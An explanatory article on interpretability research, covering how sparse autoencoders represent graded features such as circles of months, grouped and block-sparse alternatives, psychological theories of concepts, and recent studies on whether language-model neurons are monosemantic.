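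Part of the arrangement also depends on the stories. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using stories written by each. Pleasantness reappeared as the main component, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. The correlation for arousal reached 0.45 with Gemma's stories but never exceeded 0.21 with Apertus's, whichever model processed them.

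### Are these really two hypotheses?

One can object that "a continuous property" and "many very similar discrete features" describe the same thing. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so nothing in a network is strictly continuous, and enough discrete features can approximate any curve.

The line-break study partly supports this objection. Gurnee and colleagues found ten dictionary features for the character count, each active over its own range of counts, with two or three active at a time. Together the features closely reconstructed the curve through all 150 averages, with slight kinks. The researchers regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object.

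Noise can also make the two hypotheses impossible to distinguish. Two equally common, bell-shaped clumps merge into a single hump when their centres are less than two standard deviations apart. In Claude, probes for the character count had a typical error of 5 characters. If that roughly measures the noise, counts would have to be about 10 characters apart to form separate clumps, so 150 categories and a continuous scale would look identical. The weekday clumps are far enough apart to distinguish the two hypotheses.

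The two hypotheses make different predictions about new inputs when the gaps between clumps are wide enough. An in-between input should join the nearest clump or fall on the straight line between two clumps if there are only separate categories, but it should have its own place on the curve if the property is graded.

The two accounts also differ in how they describe computation. On the circle of months, adding four months is a rotation by 120 degrees, which takes January to May and February to June. The same rotation takes mid-January to mid-May, even though neither is one of the twelve named months. Twelve unrelated features would need twelve separate rules, and those rules would not cover mid-January. The attention heads that detect the end of a line are the best evidence for the graded account, because a single rotation works for every line width. A list of interactions between individual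 features would also describe this step accurately, but it would be longer. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length a "complexity tax".

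## Can a method treat a graded property as one feature?

Each latent in an ordinary sparse autoencoder has one fixed vector, so no single latent can represent a curve. The autoencoder has to reconstruct the curve from several latents, and it can do this in more than one way.

### Tiling a circle

Suppose a feature's activations lie on a circle of radius 1, the vectors of *n* latents point outwards at equal intervals, and only the nearest latent fires. For a point at an angle φ from that latent's vector, the best activation is cos φ, which leaves an error of sin φ. The error is largest halfway between two latents, where it is sin(π/*n*).

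| Latents | Largest error, one active | Average total activation, two active and no error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.13 | 1.01 |

Tiling covers a curve with latents that each fire on a short stretch of it. It isn't necessary if two latents may fire at once. Four latents, one for each direction along two axes, can then reconstruct a unit circle exactly. For example, the point at 30 degrees is reconstructed with activations of 0.87 and 0.5.

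The usual sparsity penalty still favours tiling. Those two activations add up to 1.37, while a single latent pointing at 30 degrees would have an activation of only 1. The last column shows that the average total falls towards 1 as latents are added, although the reconstruction is already perfect with four.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a more general version in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Under the sparsity penalty, the loss is lowest when each activation is too low by some amount *s*. With two active latents along the axes, this leaves an error of (*s*, *s*), which has length 1.41*s* along the diagonal. Activating a latent lowers the loss whenever the remaining error extends more than *s* along its vector, so adding a diagonal latent lowers the loss. The proof assumes the best possible activations for every input, which a real encoder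 may not produce. It also doesn't cover TopK autoencoders, which have no such penalty. Tiling helps them for a different reason. If the limit on active latents leaves only one for the circle, only tiling will reconstruct it well.

### Do tiles crowd out rarer features?

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders on such a circle. Adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly until the dictionary had dozens of them. They worried that a large dictionary might use its latents for ever finer tiles and never learn rarer features.

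Their model assumes that every latent belongs to one feature and that features don't interfere with each other. Training then assigns each new latent to the feature where it lowers the average loss most. Suppose a manifold contributes to 1 activation in 100, and one more latent would lower the loss on those activations by 0.01. That would lower the average loss by 0.0001. A latent for a new concept that occurs once in 20,000 activations would lower it by at most 0.00005, so the manifold gets the latent.

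The outcome depends on two rates. Let the *i*-th most common feature have a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^(1+α), and let *n* tiles reduce a manifold's loss in proportion to 1/*n*^β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, *N*. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary 100 times as large represents about 25 times as many features. In one simulation, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, even though only one feature, the most common, was a manifold.

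Nobody knows either rate for a real network. Michaud and colleagues measured β at about 0.05 on artificial hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. They estimated α at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from how quickly firing rates fall from common to rare latents in Gemma Scope. But the slopes they measured, 0.57 and 0.74, correspond to 1 + α in their own formula, which would make α negative and crowding out unlikely. Both estimates of α are uncertain because latents needn't match features one to one.

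Their most reassuring result was that when activations on a manifold varied in length, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, as in the four-latent solution for the circle. A likely reason is that a ReLU latent fires when its reading passes a fixed threshold, so it can't cover the same short stretch of the circle at every length. With a threshold of 0.9, a latent fires within 26 degrees of its vector at radius 1, within 63 degrees at radius 2, and not at all at radius 0.5. Activations on the GPT-2 circles for days and months do vary in length, so those circles may be less prone to fine tiling than the toy circle.

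Michaud and colleagues do not settle whether real autoencoders have this problem. They found few Gemma Scope latents with nearly identical vectors, but this rules out only very fine tiling. If 24 latents were evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours would have a cosine similarity of only 0.97.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues studied what happens when many manifolds share one activation space. They model an activation as a sum of points, each from a different manifold:

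h = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₛ

In an additive mixture of manifolds, only a few of the network's manifolds contribute to any one activation. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray. The model is used to define three ways an autoencoder can represent a manifold.

| | Capture | Shattering | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents for the manifold | No more than the dimensions it spans | Many | Many |
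| Latents active at one point | The same small group everywhere | One or very few | Several, in overlapping groups |
| How pairs of latents behave | They fire together | They exclude each other | Some fire together, others exclude each other |

Capture is a demanding standard because an ordinary autoencoder can need more latents than a feature has dimensions. A circle around the origin, for example, spans two dimensions but needs at least three latents. The latents can't have negative activations, so two of them can rebuild only the arc between their directions.

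To compare the three regimes, they built artificial activations in 128 dimensions from 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, doughnut shapes, helices and line segments. Each activation was the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. Then they measured how well each manifold's contribution could be reconstructed from a few latents, about as many as the manifold had dimensions.

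Capture was best with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and with more, many redundant latents fired at each point. Four is surprisingly low, because four of these manifolds span about ten dimensions on average, which four active latents can't rebuild exactly. The best setting for capture may therefore not be the best for reconstruction.

The test on a real model used layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and five kinds of autoencoder, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For properties such as temperature, age and colour, reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that these autoencoders dilute manifolds. On the curve for years, some latents fired for years with the same last digit, and others for years in the same decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a latent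 labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the temperature curve and another for extreme heat at the other end. Both labels may be accurate, but neither shows that the two latents belong to one scale.

### Finding the latents that belong together

If the curve is spread over many latents, one could try to reassemble it after training, but the similarity between latents' vectors doesn't reliably show which ones belong together. On the circle, latents at opposite points have a similarity of −1, and two latents that capture the circle with one along each axis have a similarity of 0.

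Bhalla and colleagues look instead at which latents fire together, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They record each latent as on (*s* = 1) or off (*s* = −1) and fit the probability of each overall pattern:

p(pattern) ∝ exp(sum of gᵢsᵢ over latents + sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over pairs)

The number *g* accounts for how often a latent fires in general. For each pair of latents, *J* is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, once the model has accounted for all the other latents. An algorithm then groups latents connected by large values of *J*, whether positive or negative, because two tiles of the same curve may never fire together.

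In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, this measure clearly separated the three groups. A simpler measure of how often one latent fires when another does also separated them clearly, but similarity between vectors failed to. When applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracked the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

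The groups still need checking, because concepts can exclude each other without being two ends of a scale, as French prose and Python code do. And although the model discounts links that run through a third latent, it can't distinguish latents that fire together because they share a manifold from those that do so because their concepts often occur in the same text. Bhalla and colleagues check whether a group's activations vary along only a few directions, which helps, but they still consider the approach unreliable. Dilution is the hardest case because its mixture of positive and negative links produces no clear groups, and it is the case they found in Llama.

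### Do manifolds explain earlier failures?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds explain three known problems with sparse autoencoders. Latents differ between training runs because many ways to tile a manifold with latents are equally good. Steering with one latent fails because it pushes the activation off the manifold. Automatic descriptions of latents are misleading because each latent captures only part of the manifold.

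The first explanation, that tiling makes latents unstable, doesn't work for a simple circle. Suppose two runs each place eight evenly spaced latents around the circle, with one set rotated relative to the other. Every latent is within 22.5 degrees of a counterpart in the other run, so their similarity is at least 0.92. With four latents per run, it is still at least 0.707. Both values are above the usual threshold of 0.7, so all the latents would count as found again. Tiling can make latents unstable only when a few of them cover a region with more dimensions, as in the earlier example of two sets of three perpendicular latents with similarities of at most 0.67.

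Bhalla and colleagues found that different kinds of autoencoder had quite different vectors, but their activations had closely matching geometry when compared only on inputs from one manifold. The explanation predicts this match. However, any two autoencoders that rebuild a curve well must preserve its shape, so the result would have been much the same whatever caused the vectors to differ. Testing the explanation would require knowing what share of the unstable latents lie on manifolds. In GPT-2, typical unstable latents fired on fragments such as "wr" at the start of a word, which don't obviously belong to a graded property.

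The case is stronger for steering. Following the curve produced more orderly changes than moving in a straight line, at least for days, months, letters and ages. But steering was also fragile with latents for ordinary themes, which no one has shown to lie on curves.

The theory fits the misleading descriptions of the temperature latents well, but it doesn't explain the "coffee" latent that responded to the letters "coff". If fragmentation were the main problem, descriptions should also become more accurate with methods that keep the whole manifold together, which can be checked directly.

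### Groups of latents as one feature

Dalili and Mahdavi begin with how many latents an ordinary dictionary needs. Suppose a feature spans *d* dimensions, its activations have length *t*, and at most *k* latents may fire for it. If *k* is smaller than *d*, keeping the error below ε requires at least

C × (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

latents, where *C* depends on *d* and *k* but not on ε. Let the tolerated error be a tenth of the length, and ignore *C*. With one active latent, the formula gives 10 latents for a feature with two dimensions, 100 for three and 100,000 for six. The number thus grows exponentially with the dimension. With six latents active, six are enough for all six dimensions.

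The theorem assumes that the activations fill a patch in all *d* dimensions, but many manifolds don't. The curve Claude uses to represent the number of characters in a line spans six dimensions, but one number gives the position on it. Tiling such a curve requires latents in proportion to its length, and ten features were enough to reconstruct it closely. The exponential growth in the number of latents applies to features that vary independently in many ways, not to every curve that bends through many dimensions.

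The Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA) puts latents into groups. On each input, it keeps the groups whose activations have the greatest combined length and sets the others to zero. Activations inside a kept group can be positive or negative, and the group counts once toward the limit on active groups even if all its latents are used. The GPT-2 version had 4,096 groups of six latents, and 20 groups could be active on each input.

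The researcher therefore chooses the largest number of dimensions a group can have. A second penalty, the nuclear norm, is meant to trim the dimensions a group doesn't need. It adds up how strongly the group passes on each direction, and so pushes the weak ones towards zero. In a test with known features, groups for eight-dimensional features kept 7.9 effective dimensions, while those for one-dimensional features fell from 7.1 to 4.2, still far from 1.

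The GPT-2 experiments compared SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders that had the same total number of latents.

| Measure | SASA | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's prediction score when using the reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption of first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption in ten families of concepts | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
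| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

For the fourth measure, the researchers chose the one group, or the set of up to six ordinary latents, that best detected a family such as weekdays. They then tested whether a linear classifier could identify the weekday mentioned in the text from those activations. The groups' large advantage shows that a single group can keep the members of a family distinguishable. It doesn't show that the families are graded, since the families tested also included countries and animals.

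Automatic descriptions became slightly less accurate, whereas one would expect them to improve if fragmentation were the main reason they fail. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that one description may fit less well when a group combines several related values.

The groups also affected the model's behaviour. In Mistral 7B, removing the subspace of one weekday group lowered the probability of a weekday name from 90% to 45% in prompts that called for one. Removing other groups' subspaces left it at 88% or more. The weekday group was clearly important, but it probably didn't contain everything the model used. For months, the researchers found eight groups that responded to the names, compared with 77 latents in an ordinary autoencoder, so grouping greatly reduced the fragmentation but didn't end it. One of the eight groups contained the complete ring of months in calendar order.

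### Blocks in vision models

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, developed a similar family of methods at Goodfire, called block-sparse featurizers. A block is a small set of vectors that span a subspace. The ideal loss charges for active blocks instead of active latents:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

A two-dimensional block can reconstruct the whole circle, and the penalty is the same at every angle, so tiling the circle has no advantage. The length of a block's activation is meant to show how strongly the feature is present, and the position inside the block its value. The axes inside a block have no special meaning, because rotating them changes neither the reconstruction nor the loss.

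Minimising this loss exactly is impractical, so the researchers tried three approximations. The first keeps a fixed number of blocks with the greatest length. The second adds a requirement that the vectors within each block be perpendicular. The third uses a penalty that shrinks weak blocks to zero. On artificial sums of manifolds, a single block recovered 93–97% of the variation in a manifold's contribution. An ordinary TopK autoencoder recovered about 53%, even when it could use as many latents as the manifold had dimensions. The artificial data followed exactly the model that the new methods assume, so this experiment tests them under ideal conditions.

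The right block size for real activations is unknown, and reconstruction quality can't determine it because larger blocks always reconstruct better. Fel and colleagues therefore count the bits needed to describe an activation, including which blocks are active, the numbers inside them, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Specifying which 8 of 4,096 blocks are active takes about 81 bits. If each block has four dimensions, those 8 blocks contain 32 numbers. In an ordinary dictionary, the same 32 numbers could belong to any 32 of 16,384 latents, and specifying which ones takes about 330 bits. Larger blocks save bits on specifying what is active but require more numbers for each active block.

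For DINOv3, a model that analyses images, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions when the vectors in each block had to be perpendicular. Without that requirement, the best size was between one and three dimensions, and a block size of one is an ordinary dictionary of directions. Description lengths differed little near the minimum, and Fel and colleagues trust the overall advantage of blocks more than any particular size.

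They also gave blocks up to 16 dimensions and measured how many the blocks used. The average was about three, and the accompanying article by Fel, Kowal and Byun, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, concludes that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions, but this conclusion depends on the measure. The measure that gives an average of three is dominated by a block's largest direction of variation. Another measure in the same study, which gives more weight to small variations, implies that two of the three methods used about ten of the 16 dimensions.

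The clearest example of a reunited feature comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Its curve detectors are neurons that each respond to curves at certain angles, and ordinary autoencoders find more latents of the same kind. But a single 16-dimensional block stayed active at every angle. As the curve made one full turn, 59% of the block's variation went around a circle once, 18% went around twice, and 12% three times. The two-turn part is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, which explains why some neurons respond to both. A control with a plain circle and random noise produced almost none of the two- and three-turn patterns.

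The researchers rendered twelve objects under a moving artificial sun so that they could control the lighting, then looked for how DINOv3 represented it. One block tracked how much light reached the object and another tracked shadow, regardless of the object. However, the lighting block doesn't fit the intended division between length and position. Its length followed the measured brightness, so part of this graded property looked like the strength of an ordinary feature, but the position inside the block also varied with the degree of illumination.

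In the image generator SDXL, moving within a block for pretzels produced pretzels with different twists. These examples come from vision models, and Fel and colleagues suspect that the method would suit language and video less well. The SASA results suggest that grouping can help with language models too, though it makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

### Choices that remain

The size of a group affects which features a method finds. Cutting SASA's groups from six latents to two raised average absorption in the concept families from 24% to 43%, so small groups split some families again. Large groups can instead combine things that a person would keep apart.

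Suppose every object in the data has a colour and a shape, and each property varies in two dimensions. Separate two-dimensional blocks for colour and shape would both be active on every object, whereas one four-dimensional block could hold both properties and count as only one active block. Merging the two blocks therefore lowers the loss, much as a "red triangle" latent lowers the ordinary sparsity penalty, so a single active block doesn't show that the network has a single feature.

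It may also be unclear where one manifold ends. In GPT-2, one SASA group fired on days, months, years and seasons, which occupied separate regions of the same six-dimensional space. This could be one feature for time, or four features that share a group. Engels and colleagues' test for whether a feature splits into simpler ones can help, but it gives scores, so someone still has to choose a cutoff.

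Nested concepts raise the same problem. In the earlier example, texts about dogs had the activation *a* + *d*, and texts about other animals had *a*. A block that spans both vectors activates on all of these texts, so the "animal" unit no longer fails to activate on the ones about dogs. But "dog" no longer has its own unit and is instead a position inside the "animal" block, just as "warm" is a position on the temperature curve.

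## What counts as one concept, and do neurons settle it?

Whether "dog" is its own unit or a position inside an "animal" unit depends partly on how we count. Suppose a library has books in three genres and four languages. We can describe each book with two variables (genre and language), seven yes-or-no features such as "in French", or twelve combinations such as "fantasy in French". All three descriptions contain the same information. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses a similar library to point out that the usual models of superposition assume yes-or-no features.

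Any claim about how many concepts a neuron responds to needs a rule for when two things belong to one concept. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied the rules people use. In 2026, several groups of interpretability researchers argued for taking the units from the network's own neurons instead.

### How people group things

On the classical view, a concept has a definition, and everything that meets the definition is equally a member. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people instead rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and an orange as a better example of a fruit than a squash. To explain these differences in typicality, she proposed that people organise a category around a prototype, which combines the properties its members most often share. In 1978, Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg showed that membership is also a matter of degree. A dress is clearly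 clothing, but a sticking plaster is a doubtful case.

This complicates the requirement that a feature fire on all cases of a concept and no others. A neuron that fires strongly on robins and weakly on penguins may match the human concept of a bird better than one that fires equally on both, even though a strict threshold would exclude the penguins.

People also favour certain levels of detail. The same pet is a bulldog, a dog and an animal, but people usually call it a dog. Rosch and colleagues called this middle level the basic level. Dogs have a lot in common and differ clearly from cats, whereas animals have less in common and bulldogs differ less from other dogs. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of everyday things. Dogs and pasta each had 31 kinds that at least a tenth of participants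 listed, while sunflowers had one. A dictionary that divided every concept equally finely wouldn't match how these people divide them.

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that similarity isn't enough to explain what holds a category together. A plum and a lawnmower have endless properties in common, such as weighing less than ten tonnes and being unable to hear well. They seem dissimilar only because we ignore those properties, and Murphy and Medin held that our theories about the world determine which properties we consider. Theories can also place something in a category by explaining it. Someone who sees a guest jump into a pool fully dressed may conclude that the guest is drunk because drunkenness would explain the behaviour, even though jumping into pools isn't part of what "drunk" means.

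A researcher who lacks the right theory can therefore mistake one concept for several. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines someone who knows little thermodynamics studying a direction that tracks entropy. It responds to heat, but also to two gases mixing, so the researcher calls it polysemantic. The post also gives a mathematical example. A small network can multiply two numbers by using

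xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

and some of its neurons then respond to *x* + *y*. Someone who varies *x* and *y* separately will find that such a neuron fires when either is large, and may count two concepts where the network uses one sum.

### Do language models group things as people do?

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models with the classic data from Rosch and from McCloskey and Glucksberg, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They clustered each model's vectors for the items into as many groups as there were human categories. They scored the match by adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The average score was about 0.45 for the input vectors and about 0.55 for the vectors at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, as high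 as some models a hundred times its size.

The models therefore group items roughly as people do. But the researchers supplied the number of clusters, so the result doesn't show that a model's own groupings would match the human level of detail.

To measure typicality, Shani and colleagues checked whether the vector for "robin" was closer than the vector for "penguin" to the vector for "bird". For most models, the rank correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2, though BERT reached 0.38 at the input layer. The layers that best separated the categories matched the human ratings less closely than the input layer did.

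This is weaker evidence than it may seem that models lack typicality, because it only tests the closeness of two word vectors. A model could represent how typical a bird is along some other direction, which a probe might find. According to Pedrotti and colleagues, an earlier study found that the typicality ratings ChatGPT gave in words agreed with people's at about 0.60 to 0.64.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. They score a grouping by adding the information needed to specify each item's cluster to the average squared distance between items and the centre of their cluster. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories. However, this comparison put the human categories at a disadvantage, because the distances are between the model's own vectors and the clustering algorithm chooses clusters to make those distances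 small.

### Neurons as ready-made units

Sparse autoencoders add choices of their own, such as the dictionary size and the random seed. A network's neurons exist before anyone analyses it. The case for using them mostly concerns the neurons in the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of each layer that processes every token separately. In many current language models, such a neuron computes

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

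where *h* is the incoming activation, *g* and *u* are learned vectors, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The neuron then adds *a* times a fixed vector *w* to the residual stream. Because *u* · *h* can be negative, so can *a*, and the neuron then pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction, −*w*.

A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. Counting poles instead of neurons can change how many units seem polysemantic. For example, a neuron with large positive values on texts about ships and large negative values on texts about cheese would be polysemantic, but each of its poles would respond to only one topic.

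In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata, who started the 2023 project that could explain few of GPT-2's neurons, attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

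Many of the remaining odd combinations come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding during training to cases related to those it already detects, and then to cases related to the new ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but the first and last cases seem unrelated to anyone who hasn't seen the middle one.

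But enough small steps could probably connect almost any two concepts, as with the months on a circle. Records of the neuron during training can help, because they show whether "diy" came before "do it yourself". Another useful check would be to mix real pairs of cases from one neuron with random pairs from different neurons, and ask judges which pairs are related. If the judges found a plausible link for most of the random pairs, the 90% would mean much less.

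Cammarata also retrained improved versions of the image classifier InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller versions, neurons covered coarser concepts but didn't combine unrelated ones. For example, one neuron detected many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. Network width, which engineers choose, therefore has much the same effect as the size of an autoencoder's dictionary. But a network computes with its own neurons, so their level of detail is a fact about that network, whereas a researcher can change the dictionary size without changing the network.

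### What the network does with a firing

One can ask whether the network uses a neuron in the same way each time, rather than whether the texts that activate it have similar meanings. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) does this for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It cites Murphy and Medin for the point that responses may seem unrelated until someone understands the regularity behind them.

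When a neuron fired strongly, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused the firing and which later neurons used the output. They then clustered these small circuits and called each cluster a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one mode that produced nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

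The number of modes depends on how similar two circuits must be to share a cluster. Judging modes by their share of the effect also gives rare ones little weight, which is a drawback when monitoring a rare behaviour.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the output. They interpreted each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, a method for reading out the concepts a model is ready to put into words (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). The J-lens measures how small changes in an activation affect what comes later, averaged over many positions in text. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

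One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes "John" more likely both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to two unrelated concepts if we classify it by the meaning of the texts, but only one if we classify it by its output. Classifying it by output better explains how the model predicts the next word, but the neuron would still not be useful to someone who wanted one for hacking.

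The 1% is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, and it covers only concepts that the J-lens can read. If a neuron's output contained one concept that the lens could read and another that it couldn't, the neuron would seem to contribute only one. Anthropic also reports that noise from some text positions can corrupt the lens's average, and has since released a version that reduces the problem.

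Grouping by meaning can lead to the opposite conclusion. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used several language-model agents to break a neuron's activations into simple meanings and cluster those meanings. They report that this uncovers hidden polysemanticity and produces explanations that match the neuron's activations much better than single-pass explanations do. Their result and the 1% figure can both be right, because a neuron that responds to several meanings may add the same thing to the output each time.

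### Small circuits without a rule for concepts

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoided the question of meaning by counting how many units a task requires. The task was subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked units by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average values. The score is

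faithfulness = (preference with the kept units − preference with none) / (normal preference − preference with none)

About 200 neurons were enough for a score close to 1, comparable to sparse autoencoder latents. Earlier comparisons had favoured latents partly because they were made on the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions have already been added together and the axes aren't special. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each unit's effect closed the remaining gap between neurons and latents.

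This count doesn't depend on how anyone defines a single concept, but it can't show that each neuron has only one function. A neuron could contribute to verb agreement in this task and to something quite different in another.

Arora and colleagues traced a circuit of 257 neurons that a model uses to find the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked out 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and grouped them by hand into six concepts, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. But the "Dallas" group included a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group included one for words ending in "un". So although the groups clearly affect the model's answers,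 their boundaries depend partly on the researchers' judgement.

| Study | What it compares | When two cases count as one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Texts on which a pole fires | They are related, possibly through intermediate steps | About 90% of poles have one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues | Circuits around strong firings | Similar neurons cause the firing and use it | Most neurons have one mode or one dominant mode |
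| Shone and Dunlap | Concepts a neuron adds to the output | The concepts are related | Two unrelated concepts in about 1% of cases or fewer |
| Liu and colleagues | Meanings of the texts | The meanings are similar | Hidden polysemanticity |
| Arora and colleagues | Effects on one task | The study doesn't need a rule | About 200 neurons are enough |

### How much do weak activations matter?

A neuron's weak activations tend to cover more topics than its strong ones. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines, and a Trump neuron that fires weakly on MAGA hats. This resembles typicality, where a category has clear cases at the centre and doubtful ones further out. A researcher who ignores the weak activations is therefore choosing where the category ends.

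Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on 300 tokens about the Titanic and 2 on 700 tokens about other ships and machines. Of the tokens that activate it, 30% are about the Titanic. Weighted by activation, the share is 3,000 out of 4,400, or 68%. If we ignore activations below half the maximum, the share is 100%. All three figures are correct, but only the last suggests that the neuron represents a single concept.

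In some small samples, about 97% of the neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were considered. Cammarata acknowledges that this figure depends on whether one counts similar idioms in two languages as one concept, but argues that the exact number matters less than why several things share a neuron. That is a fair answer to a dispute over a few percentage points, though a reader still needs some rule to distinguish a variant of one concept from a second concept.

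Removing weak activations tests whether they matter to the network. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied to zero on each token, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They also found that neurons have most of their effect when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. So ignoring weak activations isn't arbitrary, at least on average, though a small average increase in loss can hide a large one on rare texts. The test also ranks neurons against each other on each token, so it may keep an activation that is weak for that neuron.

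Strong activations are also easier to predict. In another experiment, agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easy comparison, as the "coffee" latent showed.

The simulation test is stricter. The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a model had guessed token by token from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that only listed accidental features of the known examples would be unlikely to make this possible.

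### Objections to the neuron studies

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the removal test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number kept on each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. Explaining a single prediction may therefore become harder as models grow, even if every neuron has one clear job.

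Some of the criticism concerns the type of model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few small MLPs, called experts, and one shared expert processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched and did not include it in the 7.8% of activations they kept. inneratom-ai calculates that the same rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons when the shared expert is included. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% is enough.

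The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert receives only medical texts, all its neurons will seem to be about medicine. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't tested this on Qwen3.6, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Routing can't explain the 90% estimate, because Qwen3-32B has no router. inneratom-ai plan to test that estimate with a labelling study.

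The choice of test texts also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a good explanation should predict behaviour in new situations, and proposes testing the neuron descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. Safety researchers most need explanations to hold on these inputs.

Older networks provide some direct evidence against using neurons to identify concepts. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, neuron-based explanations were less complete and less interpretable than explanations based on principal components. Cammarata argues that the design of early networks made their later layers messy. With newer designs, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 became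 easy to interpret, without more data or a larger model. This suggests the answer may differ between networks, so a result for AlexNet is weak evidence about Qwen, and vice versa.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) starts from the more traditional view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. This view is closer to that of the other studies than it seems. The "John" neuron contributes to predictions about software in one context and about the Bible in another, and whether those are two features again depends on the rule for counting them.

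Even clean neurons wouldn't provide units for the whole network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because the residual stream needs compression much more and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The residual stream has no neurons, and attention heads rotate the character-count curve it contains, so a list of MLP neurons would leave out part of the computation.

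### What makes something one feature?

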